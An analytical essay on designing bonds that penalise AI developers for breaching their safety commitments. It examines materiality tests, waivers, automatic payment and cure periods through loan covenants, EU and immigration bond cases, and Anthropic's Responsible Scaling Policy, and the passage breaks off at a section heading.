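Banks often deal with borrowers who break loan terms, but they seldom impose the full penalty. A corporate loan usually contains covenants, which are promises such as keeping debt below a set multiple of earnings. If the borrower breaks one, even slightly, the lender normally has the right to demand immediate repayment of the whole loan.

Dichev and Skinner (2002), in *Large–Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis*, studied a large database of private loan agreements and found that lenders set covenants tightly and use them as trip wires. Borrowers broke them fairly often, and not necessarily because of financial trouble. More than a quarter of American listed companies have broken a financial covenant at some point in the years studied. Yet Gopalakrishnan and Parkash (1995) reported that such breaches rarely lead to default or early repayment of the loan.

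Covenants still matter when lenders waive the penalty, because lenders get something in return. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, found that immediately after a violation, companies replaced their chief executives more often, restructured more, cut capital spending, made fewer acquisitions and borrowed much less. Some of this would have happened to weak companies anyway, but the timing fits the explanation they favour, that lenders use a breach to gain influence over how the company is run.

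A safety bond could work in the same way. The beneficiary might waive forfeiture for a skipped test if the developer agreed to run the test, delay the release and let an outside assessor watch. A maximum penalty that nobody expected to be imposed would still be useful, because it would give the beneficiary bargaining power.

This depends on the beneficiary bargaining hard. Lenders have a reason to, since they lose their own money if the borrower fails, but a public regulator has no comparable stake. It may also depend on the developer for information, or worry about holding back a national champion, and could waive a large forfeiture for a vague promise to improve. Lenders can also reasonably settle breaches in private, but if a safety regulator did so, the public couldn't tell whether it had bargained well or given in. A bond that permits waivers should at least require the beneficiary to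 publish each one, with the reasons and whatever the developer gave in return.

### The late telexes

The Man (Sugar) case shows what can happen when the authorities insist on full forfeiture. In the 1980s, a trader who wanted to export sugar from the European Community needed a licence and had to lodge a security, a sum it would lose if it broke its obligations. The facts come from the European Court of Justice's *Opinion of Mr Advocate General* (1985), the advice a senior legal officer of the court gives before the judges rule.

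On 27 July 1983 E. D. & F. Man (Sugar), a large British trading firm, submitted seven tenders to export sugar and lodged a bank guarantee of 9 ECU (the accounting unit that preceded the euro) per 100 kilograms. The next day the Intervention Board for Agricultural Produce, the British agency in charge, accepted five of the tenders, for a total of 30,000 tonnes, which put the security at 2.7 million ECU. The firm then had to apply for export licences by noon on Tuesday 2 August.

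The exporter's staff had prepared the telexes in time. But the employee who always sent them was absent that day for serious personal reasons, and her replacement was inexperienced, overloaded with other work and struggling in extreme heat. He sent them in the early afternoon, and the board received them after 3 p.m. The regulation prescribed the loss of the entire security for missing this deadline, the same penalty as for never exporting the sugar.

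Man conceded that the day's problems in the telex room were not force majeure, an event so far outside its control that the law would excuse the delay. It argued that applying for a licence was a minor formality, and that the penalty for applying late could not equal the penalty for failing to export. The British government also criticised the licensing system.

The European Commission, which had written the regulation, defended the deadline. Under the previous system, traders had obtained licences for large quantities and then left many of them unused towards the end of 1980. The Community lost revenue from export levies and had to export the sugar at higher cost. The Commission had therefore split the trader's obligation into two stages, applying for the licence and then exporting. If a successful bidder failed to apply, the Commission would know at once that the sugar was not going to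 be exported and could act before the damage occurred. It therefore considered the first stage as important as the second.

The Advocate General proposed that the court declare the penalty invalid, and it did so in September 1985. According to the summary of *The Queen, Ex Parte E. D. and F. Man (Sugar) Ltd*, the judges asked whether the penalty was appropriate and necessary for its purpose. They accepted that the deadline served a useful administrative function but not that it was as important as exporting, and they found forfeiture of the entire security "too drastic". They held that where legislation distinguishes a primary obligation from a secondary, essentially administrative one, the penalty for breaching the secondary obligation may not be as severe as the penalty for breaching the primary one.

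The Commission's argument could also be made for a safety bond. A developer's promise to report test results by a certain date serves as an early warning. If no report arrives, the regulator knows that something may be wrong while there is still time to act. The ruling would permit a penalty on that basis, provided that it is smaller than the penalty for the failure the report is meant to warn of. European agricultural law has a schedule of partial forfeitures for such lesser failures. A report that a regulator needs before it can stop a dangerous release is harder to classify, because its deadline might be part of the primary obligation.

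The principle of proportionality that the court applied governs European legislation, so it would apply directly to a bond that European law required, but not to one that an American developer agreed with a private body. Contract law also limits such penalties, but less predictably. In 1993 the Privy Council in London made a Jamaican seller return a 25 per cent deposit, less any proven loss, to buyers who were a week late in paying the balance. In 1997 it refused to help a Hong Kong buyer who lost a 10 per cent deposit by paying ten minutes late.

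### Developers that judge themselves

Borrowers usually calculate and report the figures that determine whether they have broken a covenant. According to the debt covenant hypothesis, managers therefore steer those figures to stay on the right side of the limit. Researchers can test this by measuring how far each borrower is from its limit and looking for a sudden drop in the number of borrowers just past it. Dichev and Skinner found clear support for the hypothesis. Bordeman and Demerjian (2022), in *Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?*, replicated the result and also found support in data from 2000 to 2019, though not for the most common financial covenants. The test cannot distinguish borrowers that only changed their accounts from any that stayed within their limits by running the business more cautiously, which is what the lender wanted.

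A safety framework leaves more to judgement than a debt ratio does. In 2026 Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the drafting of the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published a personal account of how the earlier version had affected the company's decisions. He understood the earlier version's next capability thresholds, which concerned weapons and the automation of AI research, to imply protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leadership thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protections ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

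Declaring that a model had crossed one of these lines could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, and Karnofsky saw little public benefit in a pause by Anthropic alone. He says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked the relevant capabilities, or that its safeguards were on track. He does not think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he wished it were not there.

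Karnofsky's account has limits as evidence. He had argued for about a year for the change it defends, and he was an insider judging the calls to be reasonable. But an employee has little to gain from admitting that his company's risk assessments were under this kind of strain, and the mechanism he describes is what we would expect from the covenant research.

In May 2025, by comparison, Anthropic activated stricter protections against the use of its models to make weapons, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. So the company had chosen the less convenient option in a doubtful case. The protections were demanding, but it could adopt them and keep operating. It is easier for a company to admit that a model might be dangerous when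 doing so doesn't stop its business, though one decision cannot prove that this explains Anthropic's choice.

A pause under the old policy was a safety measure and forfeiture is a penalty, but the two would interact. If a developer with a bonded commitment declares that its model has crossed a threshold, it must apply the safeguard, pause, or lose the money. If it finds that the model falls just short, it avoids all three unless an outsider later proves the finding dishonest. The risk of losing up to $1,000 million would therefore add to the pressure Karnofsky describes, just when the evidence is most open to interpretation.

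Anthropic responded by removing the implied commitment to pause. Its new risk reports are supposed to describe the level of risk, whatever it is, and Karnofsky expects honesty to be easier when the conclusion can't trigger an unreasonable consequence. He may be right, but removing the commitment also removes the deterrent. A bond could keep the consequence and have someone other than the developer decide whether it applies.

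### Independent adjudicators and automatic payment

Having an outsider decide whether a model crossed a threshold would help most with the problem of developers judging themselves. An independent panel has no product to launch and loses nothing by finding that the threshold was crossed. But it would still rely on tests that the developer designed and ran, unless assessors inside the company could run their own, so some of the pressure to avoid a penalty would shift from the panel's finding to the test results.

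Independence does much less to reduce a fact-finder's reluctance to impose a harsh penalty. The jurors at the Old Bailey were independent and had no financial interest in an acquittal. As Bindler told the American Economic Association, their task was to decide whether the facts proved guilt, and the punishment was not among those facts. It still affected their verdicts. *The Fall of Capital Punishment and the Rise of Prisons*, an earlier version of the study, draws the broader lesson that policymakers often tacitly assume that the chance of conviction does not depend on the harshness of the penalty. Hiding the sum at stake from the fact-finder would not help much, because the terms of a $1,000 million bond would be unlikely to stay secret. A panel of professionals that publishes its reasons might resist sympathy better than a jury, but the Old Bailey evidence gives no reason to assume that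 it would be immune.

A stronger measure is to make payment automatic. For example, the bank holding the guarantee could pay whenever a promised report is not on a public website by a fixed date. For commitments that a clerk or a computer can check, this would remove both the adjudicator's discretion and the beneficiary's chance to waive the penalty. It cannot work for a promise to run "appropriate" tests, because somebody has to certify that the tests were inadequate, and that person faces the same choice the adjudicator did about whether to impose a harsh penalty.

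Automatic payment would not keep disputes out of court, even over simple deadlines. In Man (Sugar), the deadline was noon on a named day, nobody disputed that the firm had missed it, and the regulation fixed the penalty in advance, but the court still struck down the rule. Automatic payment would shift the burden to the developer, which would have to sue to get its money back. That may discourage weak claims, but a company that has lost $1,000 million over a late report can afford the lawyers.

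Automation would also bring back forfeiture for accidents. In the earlier example with 40 commitments, innocent slips limit the gain the bond can deter to $223 million. An adjudicator who forgave nine slips in ten, but always took the bond for a deliberate breach that came to light, would raise that limit to $462 million. Nullification improves the any-deviation rule here because the adjudicator applies, without saying so, a materiality test that the parties left out.

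But the developer cannot rely on such mercy, and outsiders cannot check whether the adjudicator grants it to careful companies or to well-connected ones. Writing the threshold into the bond would give the same protection openly. For breaches that anyone can verify, the bond could then pay out small, fixed sums automatically, such as a daily charge for a late report. Neither an adjudicator nor a court would have much reason to resist these payments.

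## Materiality: which deviations should count

In a bond with no schedule and no cure period, the materiality test alone decides whether a deviation costs the developer the full $1,000 million or nothing. The parties could define materiality by the importance of the duty broken, the harm or added risk, a numerical margin, the developer's state of mind, or whether the deviation would have mattered to a reasonable observer making a decision. Under all five definitions, an honest developer's publishing a report an hour late would be immaterial and the knowing release of a model that failed most of its safety tests would be material, but the definitions give different results for cases between these two.

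### One deviation, five answers

Suppose a developer has promised to run 100 tests of whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and to publish the results before release. The testing team falls behind, so its manager skips the last three tests to avoid delaying the launch. The developer publishes a report stating that the team completed the tests. A month after the launch, the team runs the three skipped tests and the model passes.

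| Basis of the test | Relevant fact | Material? |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the duty | Testing for dangerous abilities before release is central to the framework | Yes |
| Harm or added risk | The model passed, and nobody was hurt | No |
| Numerical margin of 5% | The team missed 3% of the tests | No |
| State of mind | The manager skipped the tests deliberately | Yes |
| Reasonable observer | A regulator would want to know that the report was false | Probably |

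Small changes to the story would change these answers. If an engineer had forgotten the three tests, the deviation would not have been deliberate. If the report had admitted the omission, and the missing tests had largely repeated others, a regulator might not have cared.

Whether a deviation was harmful also depends on when the adjudicator judges it. On launch day nobody knew that the model would pass the tests, so skipping them did add some risk. A bond that uses harm to decide materiality should refer to the risk as it appeared at the time of the breach. Otherwise a reckless developer keeps its money whenever it is lucky, and the penalty does less to deter developers from skipping tests.

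### Weighing several factors

Contract law combines several of these considerations. Section 241 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, lists five factors for deciding whether a breach is material. New Jersey Courts' *Bilateral Contracts* (1998), a model instruction for juries, reproduces them:

- how much of the benefit it reasonably expected the injured party will lose
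- how adequately money can compensate for that loss
- how much the party in breach will suffer forfeiture
- how likely that party is to cure its failure
- how far its behaviour meets standards of good faith and fair dealing

In the example, the public has lost only a little of the evidence it expected, but the false report counts heavily against the developer's good faith. Most safety promises look important under the compensation factor, since no payment could make up for a catastrophe.

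The forfeiture factor is a poor fit for a safety bond. Under this factor, the more the breaching party stands to lose, the less likely a breach is to be material, so an adjudicator who applied it faithfully would excuse more deviations under a $1 billion bond than under a $100 million one. That would turn the reluctance to impose harsh penalties into a formal rule. The parties would do better to omit this factor and address harshness by adjusting the amount forfeited.

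The Restatement assigns no weights to its factors, and lawyers have complained that materiality is a vague concept. In a 1988 article quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Bruner & O'Connor on Construction Law*, Andersen argued that asking whether a breach goes to the "essence" of a contract amounts to admitting that materiality is "inexorably obscure" and a matter of gut-level judgement.

Contract law can tolerate some uncertainty about which breaches are material because less depends on the answer than under a bond. A material breach entitles the injured party to end the contract, but New Jersey courts instruct juries that the injured party can also sue over a minor breach if it caused measurable injury. Under a bond with only a materiality test, the developer forfeits nothing for a minor breach, so copying the contract standard into a bond would excuse more than contract law does.

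### Late visitors and late defendants

American immigration officials use a materiality test to decide whether a bond should be forfeited. A relative or a surety company posts the bond to guarantee that a foreign visitor will leave on time, or that someone facing deportation will appear when summoned. The government once treated any deviation as grounds for forfeiture. According to the Department of Justice's *Matter of Kubacki* (1981), a 1967 amendment to the regulations limited forfeiture to a "substantial violation". The U.S. District Court for the District of Utah's *Gomez-Granados v. Smith* (1985) dates the addition of "substantial" to 1974, but also concludes that not every violation now leads to forfeiture.

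Kubacki concerned a young man from Poland whose uncle had posted a bond for his visit. The consulate had issued a visa for a two-month stay, but immigration officers admitted him for only one month when he arrived in August 1979. Neither he nor his uncle noticed, and he left three weeks late. The regional commissioner who heard the appeal weighed four factors taken from a federal court ruling: how long the visitor had overstayed, whether he had done so intentionally, whether he had acted in good faith, and whether he had taken steps to put things right. The commissioner found no substantial violation and cancelled the bond, so the uncle owed nothing.

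In *Matter of Arbelaez-Naranjo* (1983), a man appeared 24 hours late for an immigration hearing, and the surety lost the whole $7,500 bond. His lawyer had called an hour after the scheduled start but gave no reason. Officials then arranged for the judge to return from a detention facility in Brooklyn that afternoon, but the man still did not come. The surety later produced a doctor's note, but it was an undated, preprinted form that named no illness.

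The whole bond was thus forfeited for a one-day delay, but none of it for a three-week delay in Kubacki. The evidence of good faith was much better in Kubacki, where a consular official had confirmed the two-month visit in writing. The bonds also secured different duties. A departure bond is meant to ensure that a visitor leaves, which the nephew did. A bond for a hearing is meant to ensure that someone attends at the scheduled time, and arriving the next morning largely defeats that purpose. The parties to a safety bond should expect the same difficulty if they measure every delay in days, because the length of a delay may not reflect how serious it is.

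Kubacki's four factors do not include the importance of the duty, but officials consider it anyway. In *Matter of Allied Fidelity Insurance Company* (1984), the immigration service's commissioner treated a violation as substantial if it was either a wilful departure from the bond's terms or a failure to meet their essential elements. The company had failed to surrender a man for deportation and argued that calling this a breach was "narrow and technical". The commissioner rejected the argument because the man had surrendered a week late, and only on a magistrate's order. In *Don Donaldson's Key Bail Services*, by contrast, officials cancelled a bond partly because the man had left for Portugal at no expense to the government, which is closer to a test of harm.

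This flexibility makes results hard to predict. According to the Kubacki decision, immigration officials generally treated any unauthorised stay as a substantial violation, whatever its length. A family with a few thousand dollars at stake may accept that uncertainty, but a developer with $1 billion at stake would have good reason to dispute every factor.

State of mind is also harder to judge in a company. The commissioner only had to decide what an uncle and his nephew had believed. At a developer with thousands of employees, the manager who skipped a test may know things the executives do not. If the bond counted only what executives knew, they would have a reason not to ask. The bond could instead count the knowledge of anyone responsible for the commitment, and require the developer to prove that a deviation was accidental. The surety in Arbelaez-Naranjo carried a similar burden, and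 a developer holds most of the records that would settle the question.

### What a reasonable observer would want to know

Securities law has a well-developed test for when missing information is material. In the Supreme Court case *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a TSC shareholder complained about the document TSC sent investors before they voted on a deal with another company, National Industries. The document omitted that National's president chaired TSC's board and that one of National's vice-presidents chaired TSC's executive committee.

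The court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The shareholder need not prove that the fact would have changed the vote, only that it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The document had already disclosed that National owned 34 per cent of TSC and had nominated five of its ten directors, so the court would not declare the omissions material without a trial.

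A lower court had used a weaker standard, under which a fact was material if a shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court rejected this standard because managers afraid of liability could respond by burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". A bond that counts trivial deviations could have the same effect. An assessor who receives 500 notices of late log entries may overlook a notice about a disabled safeguard.

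Anthropic already uses a materiality test for its public risk reports. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a report counts as "significantly redacted" if it leaves out information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important in evaluating the overall risk, so that readers could not meaningfully assess the company's conclusions. The test's main weakness is that Anthropic's own officers, board or oversight trust apply it. An independent adjudicator could apply the same wording to a bond.

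The test works best for promises about information. To apply it to a safeguard, the parties would have to specify a decision, such as whether a regulator who knew the safeguard was missing would have delayed the release. They would also have to specify whose decision it is, because a customer choosing a product and a regulator worried about weapons need different facts.

### A line at 5 per cent

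Formula One shows how a numerical margin works. The sport limits what each team may spend in a year, and its governing body, the FIA, calls an overspend below 5 per cent minor and anything larger material. A material overspend brings a compulsory loss of points in the teams' championship. The FIA can choose a fine or a lesser sporting penalty for a minor one.

In October 2022 the FIA announced that Red Bull had exceeded Formula One's 2021 cost cap by about £1.9 million, or 1.6 per cent. It said the overspend would have been only about 0.4 per cent if the team had treated a tax credit correctly, and it reported no evidence of bad faith. Red Bull accepted a $7 million fine and a 10 per cent cut in its permitted aerodynamic testing, but lost no championship points.

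Because of the threshold, nobody had to argue about whether a 1.6 per cent breach was serious, though the figure itself still had to be established. Formula One still penalised Red Bull for a breach well below the threshold, because the threshold separates two levels of penalty. That makes it much less tempting to exploit than a threshold between losing everything and losing nothing.

A bond could use percentages for the length of a testing period or the share of promised tests completed. But a percentage can mislead when some days or tests matter more than others. If the three skipped tests in the example were the only ones that concerned viruses, the developer would have completed 97 per cent of its programme and left a major danger unexamined. A promise not to release a model that fails a particular test doesn't translate naturally into a percentage.

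### Sorting the promises in a current safety framework

The importance of the duty is the easiest of the five tests to settle in advance. The parties can read the safety framework and separate basic duties from time limits and administrative duties, much as the European Court of Justice in Man (Sugar) separated the duty to export sugar from the duty to apply for the licence.

Anthropic's Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, is a useful text to try this on. Much of it contains no bondable promise. It sets out recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone, and refers to a roadmap of safety goals that are "not hard commitments". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, separate these recommendations and goals from the company's unilateral commitments in the same way. The remaining promises might be sorted like this:

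| Class | Examples from Version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Basic duties | Maintain present protections against chemical and biological weapons misuse, or better ones; publish an assessment of overall risk; obtain outside review of a significantly redacted report on a highly capable model; protect staff who report violations |
| Time limits | Publish a risk report every three to six months; analyse a significantly riskier internal model within 30 days of identifying it; send a report to outside reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board |
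| Administrative duties | Share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees; disclose each redaction; record policy changes in a log; keep old roadmaps online |

Several promises are hard to sort this way. The promise to maintain protections against weapons misuse looks like the most basic duty in the document, and Williams and Freund count it among the unilateral commitments. But it appears in a table column that a footnote describes as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, with no "separate or additional plans". A developer facing forfeiture could argue that the column is not itself a promise.

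Under another clause, when a risk report describes a safeguard, Anthropic will either keep its practice in line with the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". The company can therefore weaken the safeguard without breaching this clause if it reports the change, although the policy also calls for a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. Failing to report would usually be an administrative breach, but here it would be a basic one, because the company may depart from its description only if it reports doing so.

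The 30-day limit for analysing a riskier internal model runs from when Anthropic determines that the model poses significantly greater risks, so a company that took three months to reach that conclusion could still meet the deadline. Any breach would be of the vaguer promise to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk.

It can even be unclear whether a duty applies yet. Outside review becomes compulsory for significantly redacted reports that cover "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet that threshold is for the company to observe or expect AI progress at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from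 future models. A document published the day before said that its newest released model had not met it, though the company called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, since one concerns the company's overall progress and the other a single model. But an adjudicator would have to decide whether the duty of outside review had begun even though no existing model had clearly crossed the threshold.

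Anthropic applies its own materiality test when staff report that it has broken the policy. It promises to notify the board promptly only if it finds that a report is substantiated and involves "a material safety risk", a term the policy does not define. The board also receives quarterly updates on all such reports, so it still learns of lesser breaches, but later. This test may be adequate for deciding what to tell directors at once, but as a forfeiture rule it would let the company judge its own conduct, as Anthropic (2026) did when it found that its shortfalls under the policy's first version had posed "minimal risk".

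### Staying just below the threshold

The any-deviation rule removes the temptation to weaken promises gradually, and a threshold brings it back. Suppose a developer releases six models a year and gains $20 million each time it cuts a promised testing period by 4 per cent. If deviations under 5 per cent don't count, it gains $120 million a year and forfeits nothing, however good the assessors are.

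The usual answer is to add small deviations together. In TSC v. Northway, the judges considered the omitted facts both separately and in combination, and an adjudicator could do the same. A bond could also say how many small deviations within a year count as one material breach, with a serious breach still counting by itself. For the developer in the earlier example, which has 40 commitments, each with a 2 per cent chance of an innocent slip in a year, the results of such a rule are as follows.

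| Small deviations that make a material breach | Chance of losing the bond by accident | Deters serious breaches worth less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any-deviation rule) | 55% | $223 million |
| 2 | 19% | $405 million |
| 3 | 5% | $477 million |
| 4 | 1% | $496 million |

Raising the limit from one to three prevents most accidental forfeitures and restores nearly all the deterrence they had destroyed. It also makes small deliberate cuts expensive, because the developer cannot be sure how many innocent slips it will have. With a limit of three and an even chance that assessors find each deliberate cut, one cut raises the chance of losing the bond by about 7 percentage points, which costs the developer $72 million on average. Two cuts cost about $200 million in total. If each cut gains the developer $20 million, neither one cut nor two would be worth making.

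These figures again assume that slips are independent and that assessors notice all of them. In practice one broken logging server might produce ten missing records, so the bond should count deviations with a single cause as one. If the count reset every January, a developer with no slips by mid-December would know that it could cut corners twice with almost no penalty. Counting over the previous twelve months would make that harder.

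The developer would also need to log and count deviations too small to cost it anything by themselves, and it would have a reason to leave some out. The bond could treat a deliberate omission from the log as material in its own right.

### Risk without harm

A materiality test based on added risk is hard to apply, even though risk is what the bond is supposed to reduce. Most breaches of safety commitments will hurt nobody, so the adjudicator will have to estimate how likely a disaster had been. Suppose that skipping a safety test added one chance in 100,000 of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 million, but it would be $100 million if the true chance were ten times higher and $1 million if it were ten times lower. The adjudicator could not tell from later events which estimate was right.

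Even a well-informed assessor can reach different conclusions about risk and compliance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a bond required stronger safeguards from that point and the developer had not applied them, the failure might be material under a test of the duty's importance but not under a test of added risk.

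The parties can avoid much of this by listing in advance the duties whose breach always counts. In a 1985 case that New Jersey Courts summarise, Dunkin' Donuts ended a franchise because the owner had under-reported sales. The trial judge upheld the termination but ordered the company to compensate the owner for the value of the lost business. The state's supreme court reversed that order because the contract made under-reporting a ground for termination, and the court did not think it could change clear terms. A court applying the principle of proportionality, as in Man (Sugar), might defer less to the contract, so the list should contain only duties that are plainly important.

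A list brings back the any-deviation rule for the duties on it, so innocent slips can again lead to forfeiture. The list should therefore be short and contain only promises that a careful company can almost always keep, such as not releasing a model that has failed a named test. It will also miss some dangers that nobody foresaw. For everything not on the list, the bond could copy the immigration rule and count any wilful departure, and keep the reasonable-observer test for the remaining cases.

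### When a missed report is serious

Putting reports and records in the least important class is also a problem because outsiders may have no other way to find a serious breach. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's new transparency measures still largely rely on self-reporting. If the penalty for withholding a report is trivial, a developer with something to hide will withhold it.

Suppose the adjudicator has a 50 per cent chance of discovering and punishing a serious breach if the developer publishes a report, and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. A developer that commits the breach expects to lose $500 million of its bond if it publishes the report and $100 million if it withholds it. The penalty for withholding the report is nearly certain, because outsiders can see immediately that the report is missing. That penalty would have to reach $400 million to remove the advantage of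 hiding the breach. Treating the missing report as material would be more than enough to do this.

For the same reason, a short delay deserves little or no penalty. A complete report that arrives three days late still gives the adjudicator an even chance of finding the breach. A delay becomes serious when the information arrives too late for anyone to use. In Arbelaez-Naranjo, that point came when the judge went home. For a report on whether a model is safe to release, it comes when the developer releases the model.

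## Notice and cure: time to repair a breach

A developer that leaves an appendix out of a report can publish it the next day, and the public then has nearly everything the developer promised. Taking money after such a repair achieves little, and a cure period avoids it. In the earlier example of 40 bonded commitments, if the developer could repair nine in ten of its innocent slips in time and without penalty, its chance of losing the $1,000 million bond by accident would fall from 55 to 8 per cent a year. The bond would then deter deliberate breaches that cannot be repaired worth up to $462 million, instead of $223 million. An adjudicator may also be less reluctant to impose a large forfeiture on a developer that ignored a warning.

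Some breaches cannot be repaired. After a developer publishes a model's weights, removing the download does not recover any copies people have already made. If a developer promised to secure its systems before a training run but finished the run without doing so, it can add the security afterwards but cannot undo the weeks its systems were exposed to theft. A free cure period for such breaches would let a developer break its promise once without penalty.

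### What free repair is worth to a developer

Repairable breaches can be profitable too. Suppose a developer has promised to run a monitor that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks, but switches it off because the blocking drives customers away. The breach is worth $2 million a day to the developer, and the bond takes nothing if the breach is cured within 30 days of notice. The developer can wait for the notice and switch the monitor back on 30 days later. Better detection would not deter it, because it gains $60 million even if the notice arrives on the first day.

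Deterrence therefore requires a charge that the developer must pay even if it repairs the breach in time. If there is an even chance that the breach leads to punishment, the developer expects to pay half the charge, so deterring a $60 million gain requires a charge of more than $120 million, or 12 per cent of the bond. In the earlier example, the developer forfeits $200 million for a breach, or half that after a timely repair. The reduced charge of $100 million would be too small, because it would deter only gains of up to $50 million.

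The breach may also go unnoticed for some time. The table gives the share of the bond that the charge must exceed, for different delays before notice and different cure periods.

| Days before notice | 10 days to cure | 30 days to cure | 60 days to cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 12% | 24% |
| 30 | 16% | 24% | 36% |
| 90 | 40% | 48% | 60% |

These figures assume that the developer earns as much from an undiscovered breach as from a cured one. An undiscovered breach would probably earn more, since no notice would stop it, and the charge would then have to be even higher.

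Making the developer repay its gain would not be enough by itself. A developer that gains $60 million, and has an even chance of being caught and repaying it, is still $30 million ahead on average.

A flat charge also gives the developer no reason to hurry. Once the notice has arrived, the developer owes the same amount whether it repairs the breach that afternoon or on the last day, and it gains another $2 million for each day it waits. The charge could rise with delay, or the bond could require the developer to stop the profitable conduct immediately and use the cure period only for the repair. In this example, the second option would mean restricting access to the model until the monitor worked again, so each day of delay would cost the developer money.

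The charge should depend on how much a developer gains from that type of breach. If every cured slip cost $120 million, the honest developer with 40 commitments and an average of 0.8 slips a year would pay $96 million a year. But a late report might save a developer only $10,000 a day, or $300,000 over 30 days, and a charge slightly above $600,000 would remove the profit.

California's consumer privacy law gave companies 30 days after notice to cure a violation before the state could hold them liable. Duball's *California attorney general offers CCPA enforcement update, launches reporting tool* reports that 75 per cent of the companies notified in the first year of enforcement changed their practices within the 30 days. The others were still within the period or under investigation. According to ZwillGen's *First Year of CCPA Enforcement is Dominated by the “Cure” Period* (2021), the state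 had not yet imposed a public fine.

So most companies complied once the state wrote to them. The figures don't show how many had put off complying until then, which penalty-free cure encourages. The cosmetics retailer Sephora was the first company to face public enforcement. The California Attorney General alleged that it had sold customers' personal information without telling them and had failed to fix this within 30 days of notice. Sephora paid $1.2 million. According to JD Supra, the alleged violations began on the day the notice arrived, although the law had been in force for more than a year, so even this case did not cover anything Sephora had done before the notice.

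The automatic right to cure expired on 1 January 2023, and giving a company time to cure became discretionary. Attorney General Rob Bonta told Courthouse News that businesses would now have to comply from the outset rather than wait for a notice.

Free cure is easier to defend where the rule is unclear. Duball quotes a privacy lawyer who was not surprised that many companies had relied on the cure period where the law was ambiguous, and who said the notices had helped clarify how the state interpreted it. Safety frameworks also contain many ambiguous promises. A bond could allow one free cure the first time a notice settles the meaning of an unclear clause, and charge for later breaches of that clause.

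### Giving notice and starting the clock

A notice has to identify the commitment the developer broke, describe what happened, and give the deadline for repair. Under the US Federal Acquisition Regulation's *49.402-3 Procedure for default*, an official who wants to end a federal contract because the contractor is making too little progress must first specify the failure in writing and allow at least 10 days to cure it. The same applies if the contractor breaks certain other terms, such as a requirement to provide a performance bond.

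A contractor that misses the delivery date has no right to notice and time to cure. The government can end the contract without warning, unless it has acted as if it were waiving the date, in which case it must first set a new one. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *49.607 Delinquency notices* requires officials to check, before they send a cure notice, that the time left before delivery is at least as long as the cure period, so cure is available while the contractor can still deliver on time. A safety bond could treat a model's release like a delivery date. A developer that has fallen behind on its promised tests could catch up before the release, but would have no right to cure after releasing the model untested.

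The beneficiary of a bond can lose its claim by handling notices badly. *L & A Contracting Company v. Southern Concrete Services, Inc* (Judge Wisdom, 1994) concerns a dispute over a bridge in Apalachicola, Florida. L & A, the main contractor, hired Southern to supply concrete, and Southern obtained a performance bond from a surety, Fidelity & Deposit. Southern delivered too little concrete and was too slow. In May 1987 L & A wrote to Southern, giving it five days to cure the problems, and sent the surety a copy. Southern apparently improved, and in August L & A told the surety that Southern's work was satisfactory. Then the complaints resumed. In January 1988 L & A asked the surety to take "the necessary steps to fulfill this contract", but the surety did nothing, and Southern finished the job that May.

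The trial court ordered Southern and the surety to pay $642,269. The appeals court upheld the award against Southern but released the surety, because the bond covered only a subcontractor that L & A had declared to be in default, and none of L & A's letters used the word "default". The court held that a valid declaration had to state clearly that Southern had committed a material breach, that L & A regarded the subcontract as terminated, and that the surety had to act immediately. The judges noted that letters urging a subcontractor to do better are common on large projects, and that a surety needs to know when the contractor has given up on the subcontractor.

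Courts do not always favour the surety. In *Siegfried Construct v. Gulf Insurance Co*, an appeals court reversed a trial judge's decision to reject a contractor's claim for lack of a declaration of default and reasonable notice. But a claim on a safety bond backed by a bank guarantee could still meet the same objection, with $1,000 million at stake. The parties can reduce the risk by attaching two form letters to the bond, one to start the cure period and another to declare that the cure has failed and demand payment. The adjudicator should also be able to accept a late report without giving up the right to penalise the delay. The Federal Acquisition Regulation has wording for this that lets the government accept late goods without condoning the lateness.

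If the cure period starts only with a formal notice, a developer that already knows about a breach can gain time by keeping it quiet. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) instead counts its deadline for companies to report their own violations from discovery. According to EHS Daily Advisor, the deadline starts running once anyone working for the facility or acting on its behalf, however junior, has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. For stolen personal data, the Connecticut Attorney General's office similarly counts the 60 days for telling the public from when a company becomes aware of suspicious activity, even if it has not yet worked out the full impact (*Report to the General Assembly's General Law Committee*, 2024). This wording would close the gap in Anthropic's 30-day limit for analysing a riskier internal model, which runs only from the company's own conclusion.

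Outsiders may discover a breach first. California built an online tool that helps consumers write to a company about a missing privacy link, and Bonta said such a message might start the 30-day cure period. One lawyer told Duball to expect inaccurate complaints from people who did not understand the law. For a safety bond, it would be better to let anyone send evidence to the adjudicator but let only the adjudicator issue notices.

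### Proving the repair

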